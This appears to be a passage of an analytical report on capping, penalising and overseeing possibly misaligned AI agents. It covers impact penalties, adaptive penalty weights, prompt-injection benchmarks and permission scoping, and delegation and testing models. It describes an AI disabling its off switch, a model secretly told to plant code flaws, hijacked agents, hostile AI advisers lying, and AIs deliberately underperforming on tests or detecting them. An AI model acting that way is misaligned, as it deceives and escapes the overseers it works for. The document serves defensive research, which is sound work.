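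The Punjab result depends less on the agent's ability. An approver with its own aims can make decisions worse even when the agent is trustworthy. This could happen if a company used one AI system to approve another's actions. But a typical purchase in Punjab was small, and the researchers measured average prices across more than 20,000 purchases, so the trial can't show how much discretion is safe when the harm from a single bad decision could outweigh the benefits of all the others.

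## Should an AI's impact be capped or penalised?

The people in those studies faced rules about what they could do. An AI's designers can also allow an action but reduce the AI's reward for taking it. In the standard example, this penalty works better than a cap if the designers know how biased the AI is, but it can work far worse if they don't.

To cap or penalise an AI's impact, designers need a scale on which to compare its actions. Budgets can be compared in money, but there is no obvious scale for an AI that can edit files, send messages and move money. An *impact measure* is a formula that scores how much an action changes the world compared with a baseline, usually what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Designers can forbid actions with high scores, or they can multiply the score by a weight and subtract the result, called an *impact penalty*, from the AI's reward.

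### Scoring an action's effects

Designers can't list everything an AI should leave alone. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed measuring how much an action changes the AI's ability to pursue other goals. Breaking a factory machine makes many goals harder to achieve, and these probably include the one the designers had in mind but failed to write down. The AI's reward becomes

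R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

Here s is the situation, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. R is the reward the designers wrote, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Qᵢ is the most future reward the AI could collect under another goal, i, if it started with the action in brackets. The sums run over all these other goals, and the division stops the penalty from depending on the units of their rewards.

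Suppose an AI could score 10, 6 and 4 on three other goals after doing nothing, and 8, 6 and 5 after moving a crate. The scores change by 2, 0 and 1, which adds up to 3, or 15% of the total of 20 for doing nothing. With a penalty weight of 0.67, moving the crate reduces the AI's reward by 0.10.

The formula counts gains as well as losses in the AI's ability to pursue goals, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an AI from disabling its off switch. Disabling the switch preserves the AI's ability to pursue almost any goal.

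Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid puzzles, using randomly generated goals as the other goals. In one puzzle, five such goals were enough to stop the AI from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. A version that planned several steps ahead avoided the side effect in all five puzzles. The AI's behaviour also depended on the baseline, the state with which the penalty compared the world. With the starting state as the baseline, the AI blocked a pallet that was already moving. When the baseline was instead a world in which the AI had never acted, the AI saved a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt.

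When the penalty's weight λ was above 1, the AI never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the AI could pursue nothing else, so it incurred a penalty of λ and its net reward, 1 − λ, was negative.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the penalty in a video game with billions of possible states. The AI earned points for tasks such as building patterns of grey cells, and the side effect was damage to fragile green patterns that its reward ignored. The penalty needed only one automatically generated goal to work. At the default settings, the AI earned 98% as much reward as one trained without the penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. Results varied by task. In the task with the most randomness, the penalised AI earned 11% more reward and caused 61% less damage, but in another it caused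 only a quarter less damage. As the penalty's weight rose, the AI became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

### Adjusting the weight

The 2019 paper suggests starting with a high weight and lowering it until the AI does something useful. That gives no assurance about how often the AI will then cause harm. In the method from Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the operator chooses a tolerable rate of violations and software adjusts the weight to meet it.

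In their method, an AI proposes several actions, each with a score U for usefulness. One is a baseline that they assume to be harmless. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, also score every action. The penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the baseline. The software carries out the action with the highest U − λΔ, checks whether it caused a violation and updates the weight:

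new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

The loss is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the target violation rate, and η sets the step size. With η = 0.3 and a target of 5%, a violation raises the weight by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel one violation, so the weight has no net change when 5% of actions are violations.

Overman and Bayati prove that, after t decisions, the violation rate is at most

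α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/t,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the software always choose the baseline. If λ₀ is 0 and λ̄ is 3, a 5% target guarantees a rate of at most 8.7% after 300 decisions and 5.4% after 3,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

The test used 300 real software problems. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a short, a medium and a long attempt at a fix, and half the time it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the long one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each attempt, and each copy saw only four other files from the project. The short attempt served as the baseline.

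| Rule | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the long attempt | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always use the short attempt | 0% | 12.0% |

The method hit its targets closely, but left many more problems unsolved. Using the long attempt on a random 9% of problems and the short one on the rest would also have produced flaws about 5% of the time, and solved about 13.5% of problems. Using the reviewers' scores therefore raised the share of problems solved by less than one percentage point over choosing at random. One reason may be that the penalty counts differences in both directions, so a fix that reviewers consider much cleaner than the short attempt is penalised as much as one they consider much worse. In this experiment, a cap that ruled out long attempts would have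 removed every planted flaw, though a real operator wouldn't know where the flaws were.

The method's main advantage over a lottery is that the operator doesn't need to know how often the AI misbehaves. When the chance of a planted flaw jumped from 20% to 80%, the method's rate stayed at 6.1% against a 5% target, while a majority vote of the reviewers with an adjustable threshold let through 18.2%. In a simulated landscape where the risk of harming wildlife changed with the seasons, a fixed weight made the AI wait too long in the safe season. The adjustable weight earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed weight 62 when both caused harm about equally often.

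A 5% target still allows 15 violations in 300 decisions. Unless the weight starts high, it rises only after something has gone wrong, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method works less well for rare catastrophes. The method also requires data on whether each action caused harm, which operators often get late or never.

### Why prices cost more with people

A cap removes actions from the delegation set, while a penalty leaves them in but makes them less attractive to the agent. Economists have studied penalties of this kind for people who can't simply be paid or fined according to what they choose. For example, a manager who wants a large budget might have to fill in forms, collect stamps from several offices and queue at headquarters. Economists call this *money burning* because the manager loses something that nobody else receives.

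Ambrus and Egorov (2009), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, point out that the principal pays for this waste indirectly, because a manager who expects a lot of paperwork will want a higher salary to take the job. In the uniform example, they find that paperwork isn't worth the higher salary, and a plain cap is best, if a given error harms head office no more than it harms the manager.

If errors matter four times as much to head office and her bias is $20,000, the best rule lets her spend up to $40,000 freely and requires more paperwork the further she goes above that. When her branch needs $60,000, she spends $70,000 instead of $80,000. As errors matter more to head office, her choices approach what it wants in every state. With other distributions of the state, the best rule may push the agent beyond even her own favourite action in unlikely states, so that the paperwork can start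 again from zero for the likelier states above them. *Money burning in the theory of delegation* (Amador and Bagwell, 2020) gives more general conditions under which the best contract includes such waste.

Payments waste less because someone receives them. Amador and Bagwell found that in trade agreements, payments work better than a simple tariff ceiling if little enough of the money is lost in transfer. In their example with linear supply and demand, their conditions for a ceiling to be best stay the same as long as at least two thirds of each payment is lost. If nothing is lost, the two governments can achieve the best joint tariff in every state of the world.

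A penalty in an AI's reward resembles a payment in which nothing is lost, because subtracting a number destroys no resources. Nobody has to raise the AI's salary to make it accept the penalty, either. Penalties therefore look much better for AI than for people, provided the AI's behaviour responds to them.

Turner, in a blog post also called *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, now considers it a misconception to treat a reward as specifying an AI's goal. Rewards adjust the AI's internal workings during training, and the trained AI may not weigh penalties as the formula suggests. It could learn to avoid the side effects it met in training but not new ones. Overman and Bayati avoid part of this problem by applying the penalty outside the AI, when the software selects an action. But if the AI supplies its own usefulness scores, as it did in their tests on text-based games, it could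 in principle exaggerate them enough to outweigh the penalty.

Researchers are also trying penalties on agents built from language models. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) adds a penalty to the training reward, but only for access beyond what the task needs. This resembles Ambrus and Egorov's rule, which has no penalty within a certain range and rising penalties beyond it. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) considers a lighter approach, showing the agent a cost out of ten beside each tool. It builds on older proposals to charge human users for access according to risk, for example with tokens. Displaying a cost doesn't enforce it, so this approach depends even more on whether the model takes it into account.

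### A cap and a penalty in the same example

Take the uniform example again, and suppose the designers believe the AI's bias is 0.2. The best cap is then 0.8. The best penalty is 0.4 per unit of action, twice the bias, as with the charge on the manager's spending. If the AI responds to it, the penalty lowers every choice by 0.2, whatever the state and whatever the bias, and the designers' loss is (b − 0.2)². (This allows actions slightly below zero.)

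| Actual bias | Loss with no limit | Loss with penalty of 0.4 | Loss with cap of 0.8 | Loss with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.640 | 0.173 | 0.173 |

If the designers are right about the bias, the penalty corrects it exactly, while the cap still lets the AI overshoot in low states. If the AI has no bias, or a bias below 0.1, the penalty makes it do too little every time, and the designers would have done better without one. The cap does little harm to an unbiased AI, because it binds only in states above 0.8.

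With a bias of 1, the AI overshoots by 0.8 in every state despite the penalty. The cap holds its action at 0.8, which is wrong in most states but never by more than 0.8. A penalty corrects a bias whose size is known, but a cap limits the damage even when the size is unknown.

A penalty is still better than a cap when the bias is slightly uncertain. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, a penalty of 0.5 offsets the average bias and leaves a loss of 0.023, about half the 0.047 under the best cap. But a small chance of a very large bias can make a cap better. If the bias is usually 0.2 but might be 1, the cap of 0.8 leaves a smaller loss than the penalty once the chance of the larger bias exceeds about 6%.

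Using both a cap and a penalty is better than using the penalty alone once that chance exceeds about 0.6%. The designers should also loosen the cap when they add a penalty, because the penalty already restrains the AI in ordinary cases. A cap of 1 has no effect when the bias is 0.2, because the penalised AI would never exceed it anyway. If the bias turns out to be 1, the cap reduces the loss from 0.640 to 0.299. The designers can therefore set a cap at the highest action they could ever want without losing anything, and set it lower if they are more worried about a large bias.

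To set a penalty, people also need to know how strongly the AI wants its favourite action. If the AI minds missing it five times as much as they assumed, the same penalty lowers its choices by only 0.04. The cap works equally well however strong the preference is, as long as the AI can't get round it.

### When the measure misses the harm

The manager could defeat either limit if she had a leasing account that head office doesn't count as spending. Suppose leased equipment is just as useful to her as bought equipment, and she leases only when she gains by it. Under a cap of $80,000 with a bias of $20,000, she leases whatever she wants above the cap, which averages $8,000 a year. Under a penalty on spending, she leases everything, an average of $70,000 a year, because each dollar she moves to the leasing account avoids the penalty. In both cases she ends up with $20,000 too much equipment,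 as if there were no limit, but under the penalty none of the equipment appears in the spending that head office counts.

Impact measures can miss harm in a similar way. The simplest version of the 2019 method failed to stop the AI from disabling the off switch. In that puzzle, the AI shut down unless it disabled the switch within two steps. The formula compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing now, but it assumed that the AI could still disable the switch on the next step. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the AI stays on, the difference was therefore only 1, while the true difference between staying on and shutting down was 250 at the experiment's discount rate. A cap on the score would also have allowed the action unless the cap was below 1. The planning version detected the harm by assuming that the AI would do nothing in later steps.

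Overman and Bayati work out that when overseers barely notice a harm, a penalty weight of B/κ is enough to block harmful actions. B is the largest advantage in usefulness that any action has over the baseline, and κ is the smallest penalty score of any harmful action. If B is 0.5 and κ is 0.1, a weight of 5 is enough. If κ is 0.01, the weight may have to be 50, which will also block many harmless actions that look unusual.

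If a harmful action's impact score is exactly zero, no penalty weight can stop it, and the guarantee no longer applies. Adjusting the weight can then make matters worse, because each violation raises the penalty on every action that the overseers can tell apart from the baseline, but not on the harmful one. As long as the harmful action looks more useful than the baseline, the software will eventually choose it whenever it is available.

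A cap on the score fails too, but operators can also cap an agent's impact without a score, by withholding a tool or password altogether. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however well it reasons, and predicts that this protection will last as agents become more capable. Withholding a credential prevents only harms that require it, and only while the agent cannot bypass the restriction.

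### What limits cost current AI agents

Most limits on today's agents are of this kind. Software outside the model decides which tools it may use and with what inputs. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a common test of such limits. An agent carries out everyday tasks, such as making payments, while an attacker hides instructions in the data it reads. The benchmark records how many tasks the agent completes with and without attacks, and how many attacks succeed. In terms of the delegation model, a successful attack gives a well-behaved agent a very large bias without warning, which is when a cap works best.

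Two designs from 2025 show how such limits work. CaMeL requires the model to write a program for handling a tool's output before it sees that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that agents under this restriction needed a full description of each tool's output format in advance to complete a reasonable share of tasks, and describes providing this as a modest, one-time job. *Progent* (2025) controls which tools an agent may use, through general rules and rules that a language model writes for the task. In its AgentDojo tests, agents could always use tools that only read non-sensitive information.

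*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested Progent with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and handwritten rules. No attack succeeded, and under attack the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks. A rival system also stopped every attack, and its completion rates were within two percentage points of Progent's on both kinds of task. Both agents were limited, so the comparison doesn't show how much either limit reduces task completion.

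*aiAuthZ* (2026) directly measured how much a limit reduces task completion for two 2026 models on the banking tasks. With no defence, both models completed every task when there was no attack, and none of 20 attacks on each model succeeded. A strict list of approved actions cut task completion to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The list also stopped seven attempted calls that would have served the attacker, but it couldn't reduce the number of successful attacks, which was already zero. This is like capping an agent whose bias is already small, except that here the cap was tight enough to block legitimate work.

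A filter on what the agent reads can reduce its usefulness even more. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that one such filter, PIGuard, cut the share of tasks that DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed from 89.5% to 54.4% when there were no attacks. The filter lowered the success rate of standard attacks from under 10% to zero, but 8.2% of the attacks that the benchmark generated to get past it still succeeded.

More precise limits seem to block much less useful work. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent her money last week. A fixed rule must either forbid payments, which prevents the refund, or allow them, which lets a hijacked agent pay anyone. Their system, developed at Google, writes a rule for each request. For the refund, the agent must first read the list of transactions and may then make a payment only if the recipient and amount both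 appear on it.

Sapien can do better than a delegation set fixed in advance, because the software also reads the transaction list and uses it to narrow the set. A separate language model writes the rule from the user's request and the tool descriptions alone, so instructions hidden in an email can't influence it. If the request refers to something the agent hasn't read yet, such as a to-do list, the system leaves a gap in the rule and fills it once the agent has fetched the list. A vague request still produces a loose rule, and the system doesn't protect against an attacker who persuades the agent to stop working.

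Across four models, agents under these rules completed tasks at a rate within a few percent of that of unrestricted agents. Tiffany and colleagues then considered an attacker with complete control of the agent. The rules excluded 93% to 95% of the attacks in AgentDojo but only 62% to 85% in Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. On the longer tasks, a simple list of permitted tools excluded about half as many attacks as the rules did, probably because a long task needs so many tools that the list forbids little.

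| Limit | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Harm without it | Harm with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict list of approved actions (aiAuthZ) | 100% | 80% | 0% of attacks succeed | 0% |
| Input filter (AutoDojo) | 89.5% | 54.4% | Under 10% of standard attacks succeed | 0% |
| Rules for each request (Sapien, on AgentDojo) | Unrestricted rate | Within a few percent of it | A hijacked agent can attempt any attack | 5% to 7% of attacks remain possible |
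| Adjustable penalty, 5% target (Overman and Bayati) | 29.0% | 14.3% | 55.0% of fixes have a planted flaw | 5.0% |

The table can't be used to rank the limits because the harms in it differ too much. Sapien's figures assume the attacker already controls the agent, while the first two rows count how often attackers gained control and achieved their aim. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such limits. It recommends measuring wrongly blocked actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

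The zeros also come from small samples. If none of 20 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If the true rate were 1% and every task came under attack, the strict list would prevent one successful attack in 100 tasks and block 20 legitimate tasks. It would be worth having only if that attack would do more harm than the 20 tasks would do good.

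## How much discretion should a possibly misaligned AI get?

Designers who know roughly how biased an AI is can choose a cap or penalty to match. Several recent models cover a harder case, in which the AI may want exactly what its designers want or the exact opposite, and the designers can't tell which.

### Choosing which patients to treat

*Friend or Foe* considers decisions like which patients a hospital should give a risky treatment. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The hospital divides its patients into groups, for instance by age, and knows what share of each group benefits but not which members do. An AI with scans or genetic data may be able to tell. An aligned AI would use that knowledge to treat the patients who benefit, while a misaligned one would treat those who don't.

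The hospital can limit the AI by fixing how many patients in each group get the treatment and by restricting the information the AI receives. It can check the first limit without understanding the AI's reasons. Each combination of limits has a best-case and a worst-case payoff. In the best case, the AI is aligned and its information is as useful as the limits allow. In the worst case, the AI is misaligned and the facts also favour it. The *frontier* consists of the combinations where the hospital can't improve one payoff without lowering the other. The hospital picks a point on it by giving the worst case a weight between 0 and 1.

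Suppose 40% of the patients in a group benefit from treatment, and the AI's information is unrestricted. If the hospital ignores the AI, it should treat nobody, for a payoff of 0 whether or not the AI is aligned. If it relies on the AI fully, it lets the AI choose which 40% of the group to treat. An aligned AI chooses exactly the patients who benefit, for a payoff of +0.4 per member of the group. A misaligned AI chooses only patients who don't benefit, which gives a payoff of −0.4.

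Treating 20% instead halves both figures, so the gain in the best case still equals the loss in the worst. The hospital should therefore rely on the AI fully if the worst case has less than half the weight, and not at all if it has more. The same holds in a group where 70% benefit from treatment. Treating everyone in that group is worth 0.4. If the AI may leave out 30% of the group, an aligned AI raises this value by 0.3, to 0.7, and a misaligned one lowers it by 0.3, to 0.1.

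Fixing the number of treatments prevents a worse exchange, though it doesn't improve this one. In the 2025 version of *Friend or Foe*, the AI instead reports how likely each kind of patient is to benefit, and the hospital treats every kind above 50%. A misaligned AI could report a two-in-three chance for the 60% of patients who would not benefit, and no chance for the rest. These reports match the known average of 40%, so the hospital can't detect the lie. It treats only the patients who would not benefit, for a payoff of −0.6.

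### Limiting what the AI can learn

Restricting the AI's information can improve the trade-off between the gain from an aligned AI and the loss from a misaligned one. Suppose the hospital provides only information that can prove a patient would benefit but can never put anyone's chance of benefiting below 25%. The most useful information of this kind identifies 20% of the group as certain to benefit and leaves everyone else with a 25% chance. The hospital lets the AI treat 20% of the group. An aligned AI treats the patients who are certain to benefit, for a gain of 0.2. A misaligned AI treats patients with a 25% chance, so a quarter of its treatments work and the hospital loses only 0.1. With unrestricted information and the same number of treatments, an aligned AI would still gain 0.2, but a misaligned one would lose 0.2.

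The hospital should limit only how strongly the information can count against treating a patient. If it also ruled out proof of benefit, by keeping every patient's chance of benefiting between 25% and 75%, an aligned AI treating 20% of the group would gain only 0.1. A misaligned AI would still cause a loss of 0.1, because it would not choose the most promising patients even if it could identify them.

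In groups where most patients benefit, the restriction is reversed. Without the AI, the hospital would treat everyone in these groups, so the AI's job is to find the patients who should not be treated. The hospital should allow proof that the treatment would fail and restrict proof that it would work, since a misaligned AI would use proof that it works to deny treatment to patients who need it.

For a group whose success rate p is below one half, the lowest chance of benefit that the information should be able to show is

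1 − √((1 − p)/(2η)),

where η is the weight on the worst case. If the formula gives a negative number, the information needs no limit. If it gives more than p, the hospital should not use the AI. For the 40% group, this gives:

| Weight on the worst case | Lowest chance the information may show | Share treated | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | 0% | 40% | +0.40 | −0.40 |
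| 0.4 | 13% | 31% | +0.31 | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 23% | +0.23 | −0.12 |
| 0.6 | 29% | 15% | +0.15 | −0.06 |
| 0.7 | 35% | 8% | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| 0.83 or more | No use of the AI | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A cautious hospital that would have ignored the AI can now use it a little. But the hospital has to know how much the information could reveal, even though it doesn't know how that information relates to benefit. Several weak clues may together identify the patients who would be harmed. *Friend or Foe* assumes that the designer can set these limits freely, and leaves open how to derive them from real data.

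### Where to rely on the AI first

Limits on information protect the hospital best in groups where about half the patients benefit. No restriction can keep every patient's chance of benefit above the group's average. In a group where 10% benefit, a misaligned AI can therefore always find patients with a chance of 10% or less, and the hospital loses at least 0.8 on average each time the AI treats one. An aligned AI gains the hospital at most 1 per treatment. In a group where 40% benefit, tight limits can bring the loss per treatment close to 0.2 while the possible gain stays at 1.

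A hospital that becomes more worried about the worst case should therefore withdraw the AI from the most predictable groups first. The paper's example has three age groups, and its formulas give these cut-offs:

| Age group | Share who benefit | Decision without the AI | Weight on the worst case at which reliance ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | Treat nobody | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 70% | Treat everyone | 0.71 |
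| Over 75 | 10% | Treat nobody | 0.56 |

This resembles the earlier result that an agent should get more discretion when the principal is less certain about the state.

The 50% figure comes from assuming that a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong treatment does four times as much harm, the hospital acting alone should treat a group only if more than 80% benefit. Relying fully on the AI in the 40% group then risks a loss of 1.6 for a possible gain of 0.4. Even with the best limits on information, the hospital should use the AI there only if the worst case has a weight below one third, compared with five sixths when the stakes are equal.

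### How far to believe an AI adviser

A person who keeps the final decision can limit an AI's influence by discounting its advice. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study an adviser that is aligned and honest with a known probability α, and may otherwise report anything. The decision-maker has some information herself and wants the rule with the highest worst-case expected payoff. They prove that the best rule is always to choose a *trust region*, a set of reports that she takes at face value. She treats any report outside the region as if it were the closest report inside, where closeness depends on how much the resulting mistakes would reduce her payoff.

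In their medical example, an AI reads an X-ray and reports the probability that a patient is sick. A doctor combines this with her own examination and orders more tests if the patient is more likely sick than healthy. An honest report is equally likely to be any probability from 0 to 1. The trust region then runs from m to 1 − m. If α is above one half,

m = [√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)]/(2α).

| Probability that the AI is aligned | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
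|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the AI has a 90% chance of being aligned, the doctor treats a report of 99% as if it were 76%. If her own examination puts the chance of illness at 20%, she combines the two and gets about 44%, so she orders no tests. She would have put the chance at 96% if she had taken the report at face value.

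The limit is 76% because that is the average true chance of illness when the AI reports 76% or more. About four in five of these reports come from an aligned AI, and the chance of illness behind them averages 88%. The rest come from a hostile AI, which sends a high report when it believes that the patient is probably healthy, and the chance behind those averages 25%. The doctor is therefore believing what the evidence supports and has no reason to abandon the rule after seeing a report, whereas head office is often tempted to overrule its manager.

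In cheap-talk models, an adviser with a known bias can be believed only about which broad range the truth falls in. Here the doctor can rely on the exact value of a moderate report, and she loses precision only at the extremes. If missing a sick patient is worse than ordering an unnecessary test, the entire range of reports she trusts shifts upward, and she believes high reports more readily than low ones.

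### How likely alignment must be

For a yes-or-no question, advice helps only if the AI is more likely than not to be aligned. A hostile AI that knows the answer can always give the opposite one. If the chance of alignment is exactly 50%, each answer is then right half the time, so the listener learns nothing from it.

It is harder for a hostile AI to cancel out honest advice when there are more possible answers. Suppose a patient has one of ten equally likely diseases. An aligned AI names the right one, and a hostile AI names one of the nine wrong ones at random. If the chance of alignment is 20%, the named disease has a 20% chance of being right, up from 10% before the report. The advice becomes uninformative only when the chance of alignment falls to 10%. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N possible answers, this threshold lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the AI knows. Above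 the threshold, advice helps in any decision where every piece of information is useful.

Many decisions, however, involve only two actions. If the decision-maker also has no information of her own, she should generally either trust the AI completely or ignore it, and she should never trust it if the chance that it is aligned is below 50%. For the group in which 40% of patients benefit, the threshold is 60% if the AI knows which patients those are.

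The hospital's limits lower that threshold. In the next table, we assume that the AI's information is as revealing as the limits allow, whether or not the AI is aligned. We can then read the weight on the worst case as the probability of misalignment.

| Limit on the AI in the 40% group | Payoff if aligned | Payoff if misaligned | Chance of alignment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.4 | −0.6 | 60% |
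| It must treat exactly 40% | +0.4 | −0.4 | 50% |
| It must treat exactly 20% | +0.2 | −0.2 | 50% |
| It must treat exactly 20%, and its information never puts a patient's chance below 25% | +0.2 | −0.1 | 33% |

The table leaves out a drawback of fixing the number of treatments. If the information turns out to be useless, even an aligned AI can only pick 40% of the group at random, and the hospital loses 0.08.

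### Delegating some decisions but not all

So far, the AI has had one kind of decision to make. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* examines when a principal should delegate every decision to an agent, and when only some. The answer depends on the agent's *accuracy* (how close its beliefs are to the truth), *alignment* (how closely its aims match the principal's) and *reach* (the range of problems and options open to it).

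A principal should delegate every decision only under very strict conditions. Even if the agent shares her aims, she must be someone who would adopt its expectations on learning them. If their aims may differ, the paper proves that once she knows what the agent believes and values, she must rank any two actions as it does. If she would still disagree about some pair of actions, she should keep at least one decision for herself.

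Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. The paper's example is a box that is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut. The average is −$12.50, so on her own she leaves it shut. Before he decides, Bob can rule out one amount that is not in the box. But he values each sum by the square root of its size, so a loss of $400 seems to him only twice as bad as a loss of $100.

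If Bob rules out the $25, he opens the box, although Alice would rather he didn't. She still gains about $23 on average by letting him decide, compared with about $29 if he shared her values. His knowledge is worth more to her than his misalignment costs. The paper recommends delegating even if she must pay a $50 fee to do so, which is hard to accept because she would then lose about $27 on average. Its score counts each avoided loss as a gain, and the fee makes the avoided losses look larger.

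Delegating to an agent who has access to more options can be worthwhile even if the agent knows no more than the principal. In another example, Alice can come across three gambles and gains 0.67 on average by taking only the favourable ones. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also come across two gambles that never lose, which raises his average to 1.9. Alice would do better to let Bob act for her even if he kept 1 for himself each time.

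According to the paper, delegating even to a hostile agent can be worthwhile if the worst thing it could do is still better for the principal than her own best option. A hospital might be in this position if every treatment an AI could offer were better than any the hospital already had. But an agent that can do more may also have worse options, such as manipulating people, and a hostile agent would choose those.

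### Testing the AI first

A principal who doesn't know whether an AI is aligned can test it before deploying it. Testing is useless if the AI can tell a test from real work, because a misaligned AI will then behave well until it is deployed. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) suppose instead that the principal can make tests look like the real task and erase the AI's memory between tests.

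A misaligned AI then does best to misbehave some of the time, because it gains nothing from being deployed if it always behaves well, and the principal will never deploy it if it always misbehaves. Tests will therefore catch some misaligned AIs, and enough tests can catch nearly all of them. Any that pass will still behave well on some real tasks.

Testing still works if the AI picks up clues about whether it is in a test, as long as each clue also appears in some tests. If the AI remembers earlier tests, the principal can keep it uncertain by varying their number at random, but the tests are useless unless the principal commits to doing this. The theory also assumes that an AI that might be in a test will take into account the chance that its actions are real. Claude Mythos 5 largely failed to do this in its 2026 security incident.

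Tests can also measure an AI's ability, which an AI can hide but can't fake. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows that the value of such tests depends on whether more capable AIs are more or less biased. If they are less biased, the designer can reward high scores with more freedom and do as well as if it knew each AI's ability and bias. If they are more biased, the designer would want to restrict high scorers, so capable AIs would do badly on purpose. The designer can then do no better than give every AI the same set of permitted actions.

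Even an imperfect test can justify trusting an AI more. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be aligned or hostile, an aligned one always passes, and a hostile one passes one time in five. Passing raises the chance that the AI is aligned from 50% to 83%. The doctor, who would have ignored the AI's reports before the test, can now take any report between 30% and 70% at face value.

### If the misaligned AI is not perfectly hostile

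Both *Friend or Foe* and *Robust Trust* model a misaligned AI as one that does as much harm as it can. Dworczak and Smolin say they don't expect misaligned AI to be actively hostile, but they assume the worst because a decision-maker may be unable to rule out any of the AI's possible outputs. A rule that limits the damage from a hostile AI also limits the damage from a careless or self-interested one with the same options, but it may also prevent a lot of useful work.

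Suppose the misaligned AI favours profitable patients instead of trying to harm anyone, and chooses those who benefit when profits are equal. In the 40% group, half the patients are profitable, whether or not they would benefit. If the AI must treat 40% of the group, it treats the profitable half of those who benefit and an equal number of profitable patients who don't, for a payoff of 0. If it must treat only 20%, it treats only profitable patients who benefit, for a payoff of +0.2, the same as an aligned AI would achieve. The hospital should therefore use the AI for at least 20% of the group even if it is certain that the AI is misaligned. If the misaligned AI were hostile, the hospital would need a 50% chance of alignment to justify the same limit.

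*Friend or Foe* leaves partial alignment of this kind for future work. Chen and colleagues give the misaligned AI a goal of its own and find that a principal may gain by deploying it if it values deployment enough to behave well most of the time. Bergemann and colleagues consider an AI whose bias has an unknown size and direction. As in Tanner's model, the best cap depends on the average squared bias, so designers can justify a looser cap by making the AI less biased on average or by becoming more certain about its bias.

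What counts as misalignment can matter more than how likely it is. In the uniform example, suppose there is a 36% chance that the AI is misaligned. If that means a bias of 1/3, the best limit is a cap of 0.8, and the AI is free to choose anything below it. If it means hostility, the best delegation set runs only from 0.43 to 0.57. (The calculation leads to the same formula as the doctor's trust region.)

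With a 10% chance of hostility, the best set in this example runs from 0.24 to 0.76. The table compares the expected loss under this set and under other limits.

| What the AI turns out to be | Fixed action of 0.5 | Anything from 0 to 1 | Anything from 0 to 0.8 | Anything from 0.24 to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.083 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Biased by 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
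| Hostile | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.461 | 0.283 |

A cap alone protects poorly against a hostile AI, which can choose to do nothing when the state calls for a large action. Adding a floor and lowering the cap makes the outcome almost no worse if the AI has a bias of 0.2, and slightly worse if it is aligned. If the AI is either aligned or hostile, the narrower range is better than the cap of 0.8 alone once the chance of hostility exceeds about 3%.

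Even these worst cases assume that the limits hold. In *Friend or Foe*, a hostile AI can choose the wrong patients but can't treat more than the hospital allows. In *Robust Trust*, it can lie to the doctor but can't order the tests itself. An AI that could get around such limits could do more damage than either model allows for.

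## Do the results hold for very capable AI?

Letting a more capable AI decide is more useful because it knows more, but it may also be more dangerous because the AI could pursue the wrong aim further. In the standard example, the right amount of discretion depends on whether the benefit or the danger grows faster as capability increases.

Suppose the state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to W, where W measures how much the AI can find out that its principal can't. The best cap is again b below the highest state, or W − b, so it constrains the AI in a fraction 2b/W of states.

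| Case | W | Bias b | States in which the cap binds | Loss with fixed action | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
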